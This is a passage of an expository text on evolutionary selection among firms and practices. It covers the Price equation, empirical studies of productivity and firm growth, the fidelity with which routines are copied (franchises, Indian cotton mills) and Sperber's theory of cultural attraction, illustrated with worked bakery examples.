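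Average fitness is 1 and average output is 10. Multiplying each firm's output by its growth factor gives 7.2, 10, 10 and 13.2, which average 10.1. The covariance is therefore 10.1 − 10 = 0.1, which is what selection adds. Improvement within the firms adds 0.3, so the average rises from 10 to 10.4.

The covariance equals how strongly growth responds to productivity times how much productivity varies. In the example, each extra unit per worker goes with 5 percentage points more growth, and the variance of output is 2, so the selection part is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If the four firms had produced 9.9, 10, 10 and 10.1 units, and growth had responded just as strongly, productivity would still have predicted growth perfectly, but the selection part would have been 0.00025, 400 times smaller. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* likewise points out that the correlation can be perfect in a population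 where there is almost nothing to select.

The equation can also express Winter's objection. If sensible pricing counts as 1 and foolish pricing as 0, selection raises the average by 0.05 in the first year because the sensible bakeries grow. If the bakers then choose their pricing by coin toss, transmission change lowers the average by 0.05, returning it to its starting value.

Since the equation is pure algebra, a positive covariance shows that productive firms grew faster but not why.

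### Within firms and between firms

Economists split an industry's productivity growth in almost the same way. In one common version, the within-firm part is each firm's change in productivity multiplied by its average share of workers over the two years, summed across firms. The between-firm part is each firm's change in share multiplied by its average productivity, also summed across firms. For the four firms, the within-firm part is 0.3. Firm A loses 2.5 percentage points of share and Firm D gains them, so the between-firm part is 0.025 × (12.15 − 8.15) = 0.1.

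The two methods divide the total change slightly differently when growing firms also improve faster. If Firm D had improved by 0.6 and the others by 0.2, the total would be 0.41 under both methods. With Price's equation, the split would be 0.10 for selection and 0.31 for transmission change, while with the economists' version it would be 0.105 and 0.305.

Firms that open or close complicate both methods. A firm that closes has a growth factor of zero, but a new firm with no parent has no earlier productivity, so economists add a separate term for it.

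The within-firm part also includes imitation. If Firm A copies Firm D's shift system because of its results, the change happens within Firm A, but it is also selection among shift systems, as when bakers copied sourdough for its success. So a small between-firm part shows that selection among firms is weak, but selection among practices could still be strong.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) used one method for four countries, so its figures are easier to compare than those of earlier studies. It covered 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees between 2000 and 2007: 15,371 in France, 10,428 in the United Kingdom, 7,296 in Germany and 3,049 in the United States. It measured productivity as value added per employee, adjusted for inflation. In the median sector, the between-firm part made up 10 percent of productivity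 growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in the United Kingdom and −1 percent in Germany. A negative figure means that, on balance, workers moved towards less productive firms.

The more market-oriented economies did not show stronger selection. Particular industries did not show strong selection everywhere either. In textiles, the between-firm part was 57 percent in France and negative in the other three countries. In computers and electronics, it was 51 percent in the United Kingdom and −3 percent in Germany.

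These figures probably understate selection somewhat. Dosi and colleagues used shares of employment, but firms compete for customers. A bakery that buys a better oven may sell more bread but lose employment share because it needs fewer staff. The data also could not distinguish a firm that closed from one that stopped reporting, so Dosi and colleagues left out entry and exit. Earlier estimates of how much entry and exit add are small for the United States and Israel and larger for Canada.

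Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, found that nearly all the growth in labor productivity in American retailing came from productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. Much of this replacement happened inside firms, as chains opened some shops and shut others, so it was partly breeder selection rather than competition among firms.

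### Productivity as a predictor of growth

Dosi and colleagues also asked directly how well a firm's productivity predicts its sales growth. If markets reward efficiency, firms with above-average productivity should gain market share, as they do in Nelson and Winter's models and in many conventional ones.

In the median sector, firms' productivity in the current and previous years, together with their average productivity, accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth in France, 18 percent in Germany, 15 percent in the United States and 14 percent in the United Kingdom. Unmeasured, lasting differences between firms accounted for more.

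In these estimates, a firm that was 10 percent more productive this year tended to have sales growth about 2 percentage points higher, while a firm that was 10 percent more productive last year tended to have growth about 2 points lower. The two effects cancel, so a firm that was 10 percent ahead of its rivals in both years grew no faster than they did. Sales growth was associated with increases in productivity and hardly at all with its level.

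Dosi and colleagues suggest that each industry consists of several smaller markets. A Fiat 500 doesn't compete with a Ferrari, so comparing their makers' productivity doesn't help much to predict which will gain customers. But if either maker becomes more productive, it may gain customers from its own rivals. This is plausible, and they note that researchers would need detailed product data to test it.

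Another explanation is that a good year raises both sales growth and measured productivity. If a bakery fills twice its usual number of wedding orders with the same staff, its sales and its value added per worker both rise, although it is no more efficient. Dosi and colleagues tested whether past growth predicted later productivity and concluded that it did not, but that test can't detect an effect within the same year. They expect any remaining bias to exaggerate the link between productivity and growth, so selection would be even weaker than they estimated.

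Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, found a similar pattern in large samples of Italian and French firms. More efficient firms earned persistently higher profits but grew little or no faster than others, which is the failure Winter had warned about. By the paper's estimates, productivity accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of the variation in growth.

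Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed a representative group of new independent American firms. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but relative profitability had no significant effect on survival, unlike in the census study of plants that made near-identical goods. Each explained only a modest share of the overall variation in closures. Selection was stronger in services, low-technology sectors and less concentrated sectors.

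The strength of selection also seems to depend on firm size. In the four-country study, the between-firm part mattered relatively more among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger ones in 18 of 20 British sectors and 10 of 11 American ones, but in only 9 of 16 German sectors and 11 of 20 French ones. The management scholar William Barnett argues that large organizations have institutional advantages that protect them from selection. He predicted, and found, that large survivors are weaker competitors for their size, because some of them would have failed without this protection.

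Selection can substantially affect an industry even when productivity explains little of the variation in firms' growth. Suppose productivity accounts for 1 percent of that variation, which is a correlation of 0.1. In the French data the standard deviation of growth was about 0.2 and that of productivity (in logarithms) about 0.5. The covariance would then be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, so selection would raise productivity by roughly 1 percent a year, or 22 percent in twenty years. Luck accounts for most of the variation in firms' growth in this example, but it partly averages out across thousands of firms. The small between-firm part of productivity growth is therefore better evidence of weak selection than the low correlation between productivity and growth.

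Friedman's claim fits this evidence poorly. In the United Kingdom, a firm one standard deviation above its sector's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. Some of that gap reflects different products, but it should be much smaller if competition left only firms close to maximizing profit. Alchian's claim fits better, since he expected only that firms with losses would disappear and that some kinds of firm would become more common when conditions changed.

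### Has selection among firms weakened?

Several economists think that markets have become slower to reward productive firms. Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, tried to explain why American workers move from shrinking workplaces to expanding ones less than they did in the 1980s. One possible reason was that firms had become more alike in productivity, and another was that they responded less to differences in productivity. They found that these differences had grown but that employment responded less to them.

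In the Price equation, the greater variation raises the covariance and the weaker response lowers it. Decker and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the weaker response had held back overall productivity.

The change in Europe may be less ambiguous. In *Declining Business Dynamism in Europe* (2023), Biondi, Inferrera, Mertens and Miranda studied 19 countries after 2000 and found that employment had become less responsive to productivity shocks and that the shocks had become less varied, both of which reduce selection.

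In theory, recessions speed up selection by closing weak firms. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2016), in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, found that this had been true of earlier American downturns since the 1980s. In the recession that began in 2007, however, fewer workers moved than in those downturns, and their moves raised productivity less.

Selection on one trait can weaken while selection on another stays strong. Autor, Dorn, Katz, Patterson and Van Reenen (2020) found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that the share of firms' income going to workers fell in American industries mainly because sales moved towards large firms where that share was already low. The average firm's share changed much less.

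The American data in these studies end in the early 2010s. Applications to start businesses in the United States have since risen, from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.4 million in 2021, and have stayed above 5 million a year. More new firms mean more variation for selection to act on, but application counts don't show whether productive firms now grow faster than others. The evidence for a long decline in selection in the United States is fairly good up to about 2013 and much thinner after that.

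### Luck among firms

A researcher who finds a positive selection part still has to ask how often luck would produce one. The four firms had growth factors of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1. Assigning these to the firms at random gives twelve equally likely arrangements. One arrangement, in which the least productive firm shrinks and the most productive grows, gives the example's selection part of 0.1. Four others give 0.05. Luck alone would therefore produce a positive selection part 5 times in 12, and one as large as the example's 1 time in 12.

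More firms and more years make luck easier to rule out. If the same pattern appeared in a second year, and luck were independent from year to year, the chance that luck produced both would be 1 in 144. But luck can persist, as when a new office block brings a nearby bakery extra customers for a decade. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists over time and is occasionally extreme. In that model, very good results come increasingly from luck instead of skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

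Long survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss no longer leads. Alchian wrote that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. The standard approximation gives about 80 and 8, but his conclusion still holds. A firm that has lasted a hundred years may only have been lucky, and we can't judge how lucky without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took.

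### Random copying as the null hypothesis

Practices that spread by copying need a different test, because they can become popular by chance. In *Random Drift and Culture Change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) used a model from population genetics to show what happens when nobody has any preference. In each round, everyone copies the choice of a person picked at random from the previous round, except for a small fraction who invent something new. A variant's chance of being copied therefore depends only on how many people already have it, not on its quality.

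With 1,000 people and one invention per thousand choices, two people picked at random from the model eventually have the same variant about a third of the time. A few variants are very common and many are rare, and the most common ones change over time. An observer could easily invent a reason for the most popular variant's success.

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan compared the random-copying model with data on first names, prehistoric pottery and technology patent applications. In all three, the number of variants at each level of popularity followed a power law, meaning it fell as a fixed power of popularity. Random copying can produce this pattern. They concluded that cultural and economic choices are often value-neutral.

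That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. A match shows that we don't need selection to explain the distribution, but it doesn't show that selection was absent, since other processes also produce a few very popular variants. Alchian pointed out in 1950 that people may have reasons for their choices that differ so much that the total looks random. Parents, for example, do not choose their children's names at random. Copying biased towards successful or popular people can also leave a similar pattern.

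Random copying is more useful as a null hypothesis, the explanation we should try to reject before claiming anything more interesting. In the town where sourdough rose from four bakeries in twenty to ten, suppose that every so often one baker, chosen at random, adopts the method of another baker, also chosen at random. The number of sourdough bakeries is then as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. Starting from four, it has a 4 in 10 chance of reaching ten before it reaches zero. When it does reach ten, it takes about 80 decisions on average, or four per bakery. If each baker reconsiders every two or three years, the rise should take about ten years. A rise from 20 to 50 percent in one small town is therefore weak evidence that anyone preferred sourdough.

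A hundred towns would be much better evidence than one. If sourdough started at 20 percent in all of them and bakers copied at random, it would vanish from some towns and take over others, but its average share would stay close to 20 percent. If the average rose to 50 percent, chance would be a very poor explanation, but selection would not be the only alternative.

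## How faithfully organizations copy their practices

Selection among practices has a lasting effect only if copies resemble their originals. Suppose one bakery makes 20 more loaves per worker each day than the ordinary bakeries in its town. An assistant leaves to open her own shop and reproduces half of that advantage, a rival copies her shop and reproduces half of hers, and so on. The advantage falls to 10 loaves, then to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so about 6 percent is left after four generations. If each copy keeps a fraction r of its parent's advantage, the fraction left after n generations is r to the power n. With r = 0.99, about 37 percent is left after a hundred generations.

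Selection can replace what copying loses, but only up to a limit. Suppose bakers mostly copy the better shops, so that selection raises the average advantage by one loaf each generation, and copying then keeps a fraction r of the total. The advantage stops growing when each generation's loss equals its gain, which happens at r/(1 − r) loaves. That is 1 loaf if r is 0.5, 9 if r is 0.9 and 99 if r is 0.99.

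In both calculations, a baker can copy part of a practice. But a method whose steps all depend on one another is more likely to work or fail as a whole. Someone who copies a 500-step process and gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will get all of them right only about 61 percent of the time.

### Generative replication

A photocopy of a sourdough recipe meets the usual conditions for replication (causation, resemblance and transfer of information), but it can't bake bread or make another photocopy. Hodgson and Knudsen, in *Generative Replication and the Evolution of Complexity*, argue that this kind of copying can never produce anything more complex than what it started with. They reserve the term "generative replicator" for things that meet four conditions:

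1. Causation: without the source, the copy would not exist.
2. Similarity: the copy can replicate too, and its mechanisms resemble those of the source. Errors in these mechanisms also pass on with some fidelity.
3. Information transfer: the copy gets these mechanisms from the source.
4. A conditional generative mechanism: the replicator is a material thing that responds to signals from its surroundings with instructions that guide the development of its interactor.

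The fourth condition is the new one and comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann argued that below a critical size such machines can build only simpler ones, while above it they can build more complex ones. Hodgson and Knudsen infer that a replicator has to pass on a way of building things, not just a finished product. A baker who has learned to add water when the dough feels stiff can deal with flour her teacher never used, while someone with only a list of quantities can't. The condition admits habits and routines but excludes photocopies, birds' nests and ideas, which aren't material.

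Their example of a routine is the drill of a gun crew in the Second World War. Just before each shot, the crew stopped work and stood to attention until the gun had fired. This slowed the firing, and none of the experts who studied the problem knew why the crew did it. An old colonel who watched them realized that they were going through the motions of holding horses. The gun dated from the Boer War, when horses had pulled it, and the army had kept drilling recruits in the same movements after trucks replaced the horses. The story is an anecdote, but it shows that an organization can copy a routine accurately for decades without anyone understanding it, and that accurate copying preserves useless steps along with useful ones.

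Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish two ways in which a routine can go wrong. In a read error, a crew that knows the drill mishears an order and botches one shot, but the next recruits still learn the correct drill. In a copy error, the recruits learn the wrong drill. To compare the two, Hodgson and Knudsen simulated 100 entities in a ring for 10,000 rounds. Each entity was in one of two states, and its replicator consisted of eight probabilities that determined its next state, one for each combination of its own state and its two neighbors' states. Read errors reversed the outcome, and copy errors added random noise to the probabilities. The population came close to the maximum complexity score when there were no copy errors, even if half of the readings were wrong, but it never did when there were any copy errors.

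They conclude that complexity can grow in a noisy society as long as copy error stays close to zero. The model doesn't support so strict a limit for real populations, because it replaces a failed replicator with a random one, whereas in most real populations the descendants of successful members fill the gap. Selection in the model can therefore remove bad copies but can't multiply good ones, and bacteria rely on multiplying good copies to keep their genes working despite mutation. The noise also accumulates without correction. Even the lowest level they tried, a typical change of 0.01 per round, adds up over 10,000 rounds to a drift of about 1, the whole range of a probability.

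Read errors and copy errors are also harder to separate in a bakery than in a cell. In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen acknowledge that habits replicate through behavior, so an apprentice sees what the baker does and not the disposition behind it. If the baker misjudges the dough while the apprentice is watching, the apprentice may learn the mistake, which turns a read error into a copy error. An apprentice who watches two hundred batches will probably learn the underlying rule anyway. Routines thus meet the four conditions well when training is long and repetitive, as in military drill, and badly when a rival tries to infer the routine from a finished loaf.

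### Branches and franchises

Firms are most likely to copy a practice accurately when the practice is their own. Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski's *Replication as Strategy* (2001) describes chains that grow by opening many similar outlets. Such a chain must first find out what makes its business work, then copy it on a large scale. Ideally, it would discover what Winter and Szulanski call the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. This is the complete and correct list of the features worth copying and the places where they would work. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss 2009) explains that nobody can know this list in advance, so the firm copies a template, such as a successful outlet, and learns from the results.

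A firm that doesn't know which features of a practice matter has a good reason to copy all of them. Under a policy called "Copy Exactly", the chip maker Intel reproduces its development plant in each high-volume factory, including the equipment, suppliers, plumbing, clean room and training methods. It even uses the same wall paint, which probably makes no difference but costs less to copy than to test.

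Winter and Szulanski, with Dimo Ringov and Robert Jensen, tested the value of exact copying in *Reproducing Knowledge* (2012). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, which describes an earlier version of the study, they followed nearly 2,500 outlets of an American franchise that sold photocopying, office supplies and business services. The outlets opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed in that period. Head office recommended twelve products and the share of sales each should bring in, from 36 percent for the first to 2 percent for the last. Outlets whose sales differed from this mix by one standard deviation were twice as likely to fail, after allowing for size, past growth and nearby competitors. Outlets that relied more on products outside the list were also more likely to fail.

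Some of these outlets may have tried other products because they were already in trouble, and controlling for past growth only partly deals with that. The researchers also had no data on profits, so some departures from the mix may have been profitable for the outlets that survived them. Fewer than one in twenty outlets closed, so closures can't have done much to keep the outlets alike, and head office's training probably did far more.

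### Spin-offs and staff who move

When employees leave to found their own firm, no head office corrects any mistakes they make in copying their old employer's practices. The economist Steven Klepper traced the origins of American car makers from the 1890s onwards and found that firms founded by former employees of the leading car makers tended to outlive other new entrants. The leading firms also produced more of these spin-offs. Successful parents thus tended to have successful offspring, as Lewontin's third condition requires. But this pattern could also arise without any copying, if the leading car makers hired people who would have done well anywhere.

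Klepper also thought that many spin-offs began with a disagreement. Ransom Olds, for instance, left Olds Motor Works in 1904 after quarreling with its managers and founded a rival car maker, Reo. A founder like Olds uses most of what he knows in the new firm and deliberately changes the part he quarreled about.

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, came closer to separating copied routines from other advantages. He studied Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996 and traced which firms their founders had come from. Firms whose founders brought more resources and routines from a parent were less likely to fail. Founders can inherit clients and contacts as well as routines, but firms whose founders came from several parents did worse than firms with a single parent, when they should have done better if only clients and contacts mattered. That fits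 his argument that founders who bring different routines have to reconcile them. Spin-offs from failing firms also did worse, although a failing firm has fewer clients to pass on as well as poorer methods. Former senior partners of large firms were also less successful founders, perhaps because they brought procedures too elaborate for a small office.

Phillips's evidence for inheritance is indirect because he measured how long firms lasted, not how similar their routines were. He also found that a parent firm was more likely to fail after a member left to start a new one, a harm that passing on genes doesn't cause. Although a bakery still has its method after an assistant copies it, a partner who leaves a law firm can take its clients with her.

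Most people who move between firms join an existing one, and their effect seems to be much smaller. Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov (2012) studied Danish manufacturers and found that those that hired workers from more productive firms became more productive the next year. The average firm's gain was equivalent to about 0.35 percent a year.

### Thirty-eight practices in Indian cotton mills

The other two routes are consultants and imitation. Hodgson and Knudsen suspect that organizations imitate one another less well than people do. Humans have had millions of years to evolve the ability to notice what matters in someone else's behavior, whereas complex organizations are very recent.

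Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), tested how well consultants could transfer good management to 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai. The firms wove cotton cloth in 28 plants and averaged about 270 employees. The researchers listed 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording defects, servicing machines before they break and tracking stocks of yarn. Most of the plants already kept many records but made little use of them. Among the plants that would get the most help, 93 percent recorded quality defects, 29 percent monitored them daily, and none had a standard system for acting on the records.

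Consultants spent a month in each experimental plant, diagnosing its problems and recommending changes. In a randomly chosen group, they then spent four more months helping managers make the changes. In that group, output rose by 9.4 percent compared with the control plants, and total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all inputs, rose by 17 percent in the first year. The researchers estimated that profits rose by about $325,000 a year per plant, roughly doubling them.

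Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the same firms in 2017 and scored them on the same list.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with a diagnosis and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with a diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Other plants of the firms that got help | about 30% | 47% | 47% |

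The plants that got help had lost 40 percent of their gain, a loss of about 6 percent a year by the researchers' estimate. According to the published version (2020), they had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but had since added others, which made the net loss smaller. Even so, the gap between these plants and the control plants was as large as in 2011, about 20 percentage points after adjusting for their starting scores. The researchers also estimate that the treated firms ran about 50 percent more looms per employee than they would have without the help. The researchers had no output figures for 2017, so they inferred from the looms that output per worker was about 35 percent higher. All of these estimates are rough because the study covered only 17 firms.

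If the practices kept disappearing at 6 percent a year, only about 5 percent of the gain would be left after fifty years. That is probably too pessimistic, because the losses were concentrated in certain practices. For 14 of the 38 practices, including preventive maintenance and recording defects by type, no plant that adopted the practice later dropped it. Plants most often stopped posting written procedures on the wall and holding daily meetings about defects. A single r for a whole system of management does not distinguish practices that last from those that need a director's daily attention.

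The last row of the table shows copying inside firms. Owners themselves carried the practices from the plants the consultants had helped to plants where the consultants never worked. By 2017 the two sets of plants used nearly the same practices. The correlation between them, practice by practice, was 0.91 in 2008, fell to 0.81 in 2011 when the helped plants moved ahead, and was back at 0.91 in 2017.

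There was almost no such copying between firms. Bloom and colleagues found no control firm that reported learning from a treated one, although all of them made cloth in the same area. On average, practices at more than a hundred other plants around Mumbai did not change between 2008 and 2011. The main obstacle seems to have been a lack of information. Many owners had never heard of the practices or didn't believe they would be profitable, and the consultants often had to try the easiest changes in one part of a factory before the directors would agree to more.

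Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms either, although economists have typically believed that it does, according to NBER's *Does Management Matter?*, a digest of the 2013 study. These firms had been in business for 20 years on average without making changes that could double their profits. Bloom and colleagues suggest that well-managed firms couldn't easily take business from the others because their own managers had no time to run more plants.

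Only one of the 17 firms was closing in 2017, and it had received the consultants' help. Its owner had died, no close male relative was available to take over, and his widow was selling the site, which was worth more as land for housing. Seventeen firms are too few to measure selection in an industry, but the change among these firms came almost entirely from management practices being taught and forgotten, not from better-managed firms surviving.

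### Why copies fall short

Much of the knowledge in an organization is tacit, meaning that its members can use it but can't fully explain it. The Indian experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Control plants received a detailed written analysis and recommendations, and raised their scores by 12 points. Plants where consultants also stayed to work alongside the managers gained 35 points. Hodgson and Knudsen likewise observe that successful transfers of routines usually combine written instructions with a good deal of personal contact.

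Practices also depend on particular people. The helped plants dropped 16.7 percent of the 38 practices after 2011, well over half of them when a new plant manager arrived. Firms can write down a manager's procedures but can't copy the manager, whereas they could copy an AI system doing the same job. Plants dropped other practices because the directors had become busy with other businesses. The army's gun drill avoided both problems because it didn't depend on any one sergeant and every recruit repeated it many times.

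Differences in local conditions are a third reason people copy loosely, and sometimes a good one. A company that sells shampoo in India, for example, does well to put it in smaller, cheaper packets. But managers can easily overestimate how special their market is. BYU News describes two people who held the rights to the American franchise Mail Boxes Etc., one in Austria and one in Canada. Both thought the standard plan wouldn't suit their markets. The Austrian rights holder changed it at the start by recruiting more educated franchisees who could innovate. These franchisees wanted higher returns than the business produced, and the network grew slowly. The Canadian rights holder copied the plan exactly for four years, and only then felt he knew which parts he could safely change. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with the study of the 2,500 outlets.

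### Imperfect copying as a source of variation

Perfect copying would also eventually stop selection, because no new variants would arise. Hodgson and Knudsen accept this and treat the imperfect copying of habits and routines, whether by accident, experiment or design, as one source of variation. This matters more for firms than for bacteria, which are so numerous that even accurate copying produces many mutants. If one in every thousand outlets changed a practice, a chain of 2,500 outlets would have only two or three new variants to learn from.

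Franchises depend partly on departures from the standard format. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* examines local managers in one franchise network who acted on their own initiative. Their initiatives made it easier to start passing new knowledge back to the center, but possibly harder to put that knowledge into practice. McDonald's got its fish sandwich from Lou Groen, a Cincinnati franchisee who was losing business on Fridays because many of his Catholic customers didn't eat meat that day.

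Groen added the fish sandwich on purpose to solve a problem, and McDonald's then copied it in thousands of restaurants. Accidental copying errors are a much worse source of improvement, since most random changes to a working method make it worse. If they all push in the same direction, they can also reshape a practice regardless of how well it works. Changes of either kind can accumulate only if later copies preserve them, which is why Hodgson and Knudsen require that errors themselves be copied with some fidelity. If every restaurant had changed the fish sandwich as freely as Groen changed the menu, the chain would have had plenty of variation but would not have kept the sandwich.

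## Cultural attraction as a rival to replication

A practice can stay stable even when people copy it inaccurately. Ten bakers who learn sourdough from ten garbled descriptions may all end up letting the dough rise for about twelve hours, because that is how long their bakeries are shut at night. In *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (1996) bases a general theory of culture on this possibility. He argues that people seldom copy ideas and practices but rebuild them from partial evidence, and that the results are alike because people have similar minds and live in similar settings.

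### Rebuilding instead of copying

Sperber describes culture as long causal chains in which things in people's heads alternate with public things such as speech, texts and tools. For example, a baker's idea of a method leads her to make a loaf, and a rival, who can't see her idea, infers the method from the loaf. Sperber treats every link as a transformation, and replication as the limiting case in which nothing changes.

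Learning a word takes both imitation and inference. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, accept that a child imitates the sound of "dog". But she can't imitate its meaning, because nobody can observe a meaning. Having heard "what a nice dog!" while looking at a terrier, she has to work out that the word also covers poodles and doesn't cover cats. Similarly, a student who takes notes may silently correct the lecturer's spelling mistake, so the spelling in her notes isn't copied from the board.

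A causal chain linking very similar items is therefore not enough to show inheritance, as Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Hodgson and Knudsen agree about laughter, which they class as contagion. They disagree with Sperber about how much of culture spreads this way rather than being learned from others, as skills are in an apprenticeship.

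Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares human learners to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy darker than its original. If someone copies a note, then copies the copy, and so on, the page eventually turns black. From then on the machine makes perfect copies, and someone who sees only the black sheets will think it works. Long-lived traditions may be like the black sheets, passed on accurately because they already have the form our minds would give them.

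### What an attractor is

The possible forms of a practice make up a space, such as the range of times for which dough could rise. An attractor is a point in that space towards which people's versions tend to move. Someone who learns from a version near the attractor will, on average, produce one that is nearer still, though some people's versions will move away from it. Close to the attractor the changes are small and tend to cancel out, so the result looks like faithful copying.

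A variant can also be common because people prefer to copy it. Preferential copying changes how many people use each version, while attraction changes the versions themselves. Attraction can occur without preferential copying. If each person in a chain sees only the previous person's version, nobody can choose which version to copy, but everyone can still distort it in the same direction. Attraction can also occur when there are no differences for selection to act on. If every bakery in town lets its dough rise for eight hours, new bakers may still drift towards twelve.

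Calling something an attractor doesn't explain it, any more than calling a surviving firm "fit" explains its survival. Claidière and colleagues say that attractors are statistical descriptions, and that the explanation has to come from what they call factors of attraction. Some of these factors belong to people and others to their surroundings. Human color vision makes certain shades of red stand out, so speakers of a language settle on much the same meaning for "red" whichever samples they saw as children. Vision does much less to fix the meaning of "indigo", but where cloth dyed with indigo is common, it can keep the word's meaning stable.

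### Selection against a pull

A simple model shows how attraction limits selection. Let z be the average of some trait in a population and a the attractor. In each round of learning, selection adds S to the average, and rebuilding pulls it back by a fraction c of its distance from the attractor:

change in z = S − c(z − a)

These are the selection and transmission terms of Price's equation, with the transmission term given a particular form. The average stops moving when the two parts are equal, which happens at:

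z = a + S/c

Suppose the attractor for rising time is twelve hours, and customers prefer bread that has risen for longer, so selection adds 0.1 hours (six minutes) per round. In a town where rebuilding removes half of any departure from twelve hours (c = 0.5), the average settles at 12.2 hours, while in a town where it removes one hundredth (c = 0.01), the average settles at 22 hours. The customers' preference is equally strong in both towns, but it moves the average fifty times as far from twelve hours in the second.

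The effect of selection therefore depends on S/c, not on S alone. Where c is large, we can learn about the bakers and their working day from the average, but almost nothing about customers. Where c is small, even weak selection can move a practice a long way, but the average takes 69 rounds to cover half the distance, compared with one round when c = 0.5. The model also suggests a test. If customers stop caring about long-risen bread, the first town will return to nearly twelve hours almost at once, while the second will keep most of its extra hours for decades.

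The Indian cotton mills that Bloom and colleagues studied lost about 6 percent of their improvement in management each year after the consultants left. If that loss works like the pull in the model, c is about 0.06 a year, and a steady gain of one point a year could sustain a limited but not negligible lead of about 17 points. However, some of the loss came from managers leaving rather than from rebuilding.

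The model favors selection in one respect, because it holds S constant. Selection depends on differences between bakers, which rebuilding shrinks. With c = 0.5, each round of rebuilding halves those differences and cuts the variance to a quarter, so selection weakens unless new differences keep arising.

### Chains, bloodletting and portraits

Psychologists measure this pull with transmission chains, in which each participant learns from what the previous one produced. Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky published a clean example in 2007. Participants saw a bar and guessed the length of a second bar, and feedback gradually taught them how the two lengths were related. They then answered without feedback, and their answers, mistakes included, became the lesson for the next person. Each chain had nine people, and the first was taught a rising straight line, a falling line,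 a U-shaped curve or random pairs of lengths. Most chains converged on a rising straight line, often within a few people, whatever the first person was taught, and the rest ended with a falling one.

The chains that started with a rising line passed it on accurately, and those that started with a curve lost it, although the participants and the task were the same. So accurate transmission of one relationship doesn't show that people are good at copying relationships in general. Griffiths and Kalish had shown mathematically that, under certain assumptions, a long enough chain of learners ends up reflecting only the learners' prior expectations.

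Chain experiments leave out the histories of real practices, in which people choose whom to follow. Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier tried to connect experiment and history in a 2015 study of bloodletting, which European doctors practiced for some two thousand years although it harmed most patients. They first searched ethnographic records and found bloodletting in many unrelated societies, which used it for different illnesses and in different ways, so the prestige of ancient Greek physicians can't explain its spread across cultures. They then ran three chain experiments in the United States. Stories in which someone is cured by losing blood survived more retellings than stories about some other common treatments. In the third experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into a story about deliberate bloodletting.

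This is good evidence that bloodletting is easy to remember and reinvent. It is weaker evidence about why doctors kept doing it, since retelling a story is much easier and safer than opening a vein. Western doctors largely gave it up during the nineteenth century, when some had begun to count how many patients recovered, which suggests that people can abandon an attractive idea once they look at results.

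Babies and adults tend to prefer faces that look straight at them, so Morin (2013) predicted that Renaissance portrait painters would come to favor a direct gaze. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) summarize his findings. Portraits with a direct gaze became more common over time, and modern art books are more likely to reproduce them. The change came about because younger painters, who used the direct gaze more, replaced older ones. Individual painters didn't use it more as they aged.

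The art books are a case of selection, because editors choose among portraits without altering them. The change in the studios is harder to classify. Apprentices may have altered their masters' style toward what they found appealing, or they may have chosen to copy existing portraits whose sitters looked at the viewer. Morin later conceded that the answer may depend on whether we count painters or portraits, just as the spread of sourdough looked different when we counted bakeries than when we counted methods.

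Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas (2014) came closest to separating the two processes by experiment. In one version, people retold urban legends along a chain, and the more disgusting details survived better. In the other, people could choose whether to read a story and pass it on but could not change it, and they again favored the more disgusting material. Material low in disgust disappeared completely in the second version, while some of it remained in the first. Acerbi and Mesoudi infer that choosing had the larger effect. That is reasonable for those stories, but the comparison is rough because the two tasks differ in so many ways.

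Cultural attraction can come from physical settings as well as from minds. Miton, Sperber and colleagues had people pass rhythms along a chain by playing them on drums, and varied the distance between the drums and the order in which people had to strike them. Different distances and orders produced different rhythms. A practice can thus be stable in one workplace and change in another because the furniture is arranged differently.

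### Can selection work on poor copies?

Sperber and others argued that selection can have little effect on culture because people transform what they learn. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accepted the premise but built three models to show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

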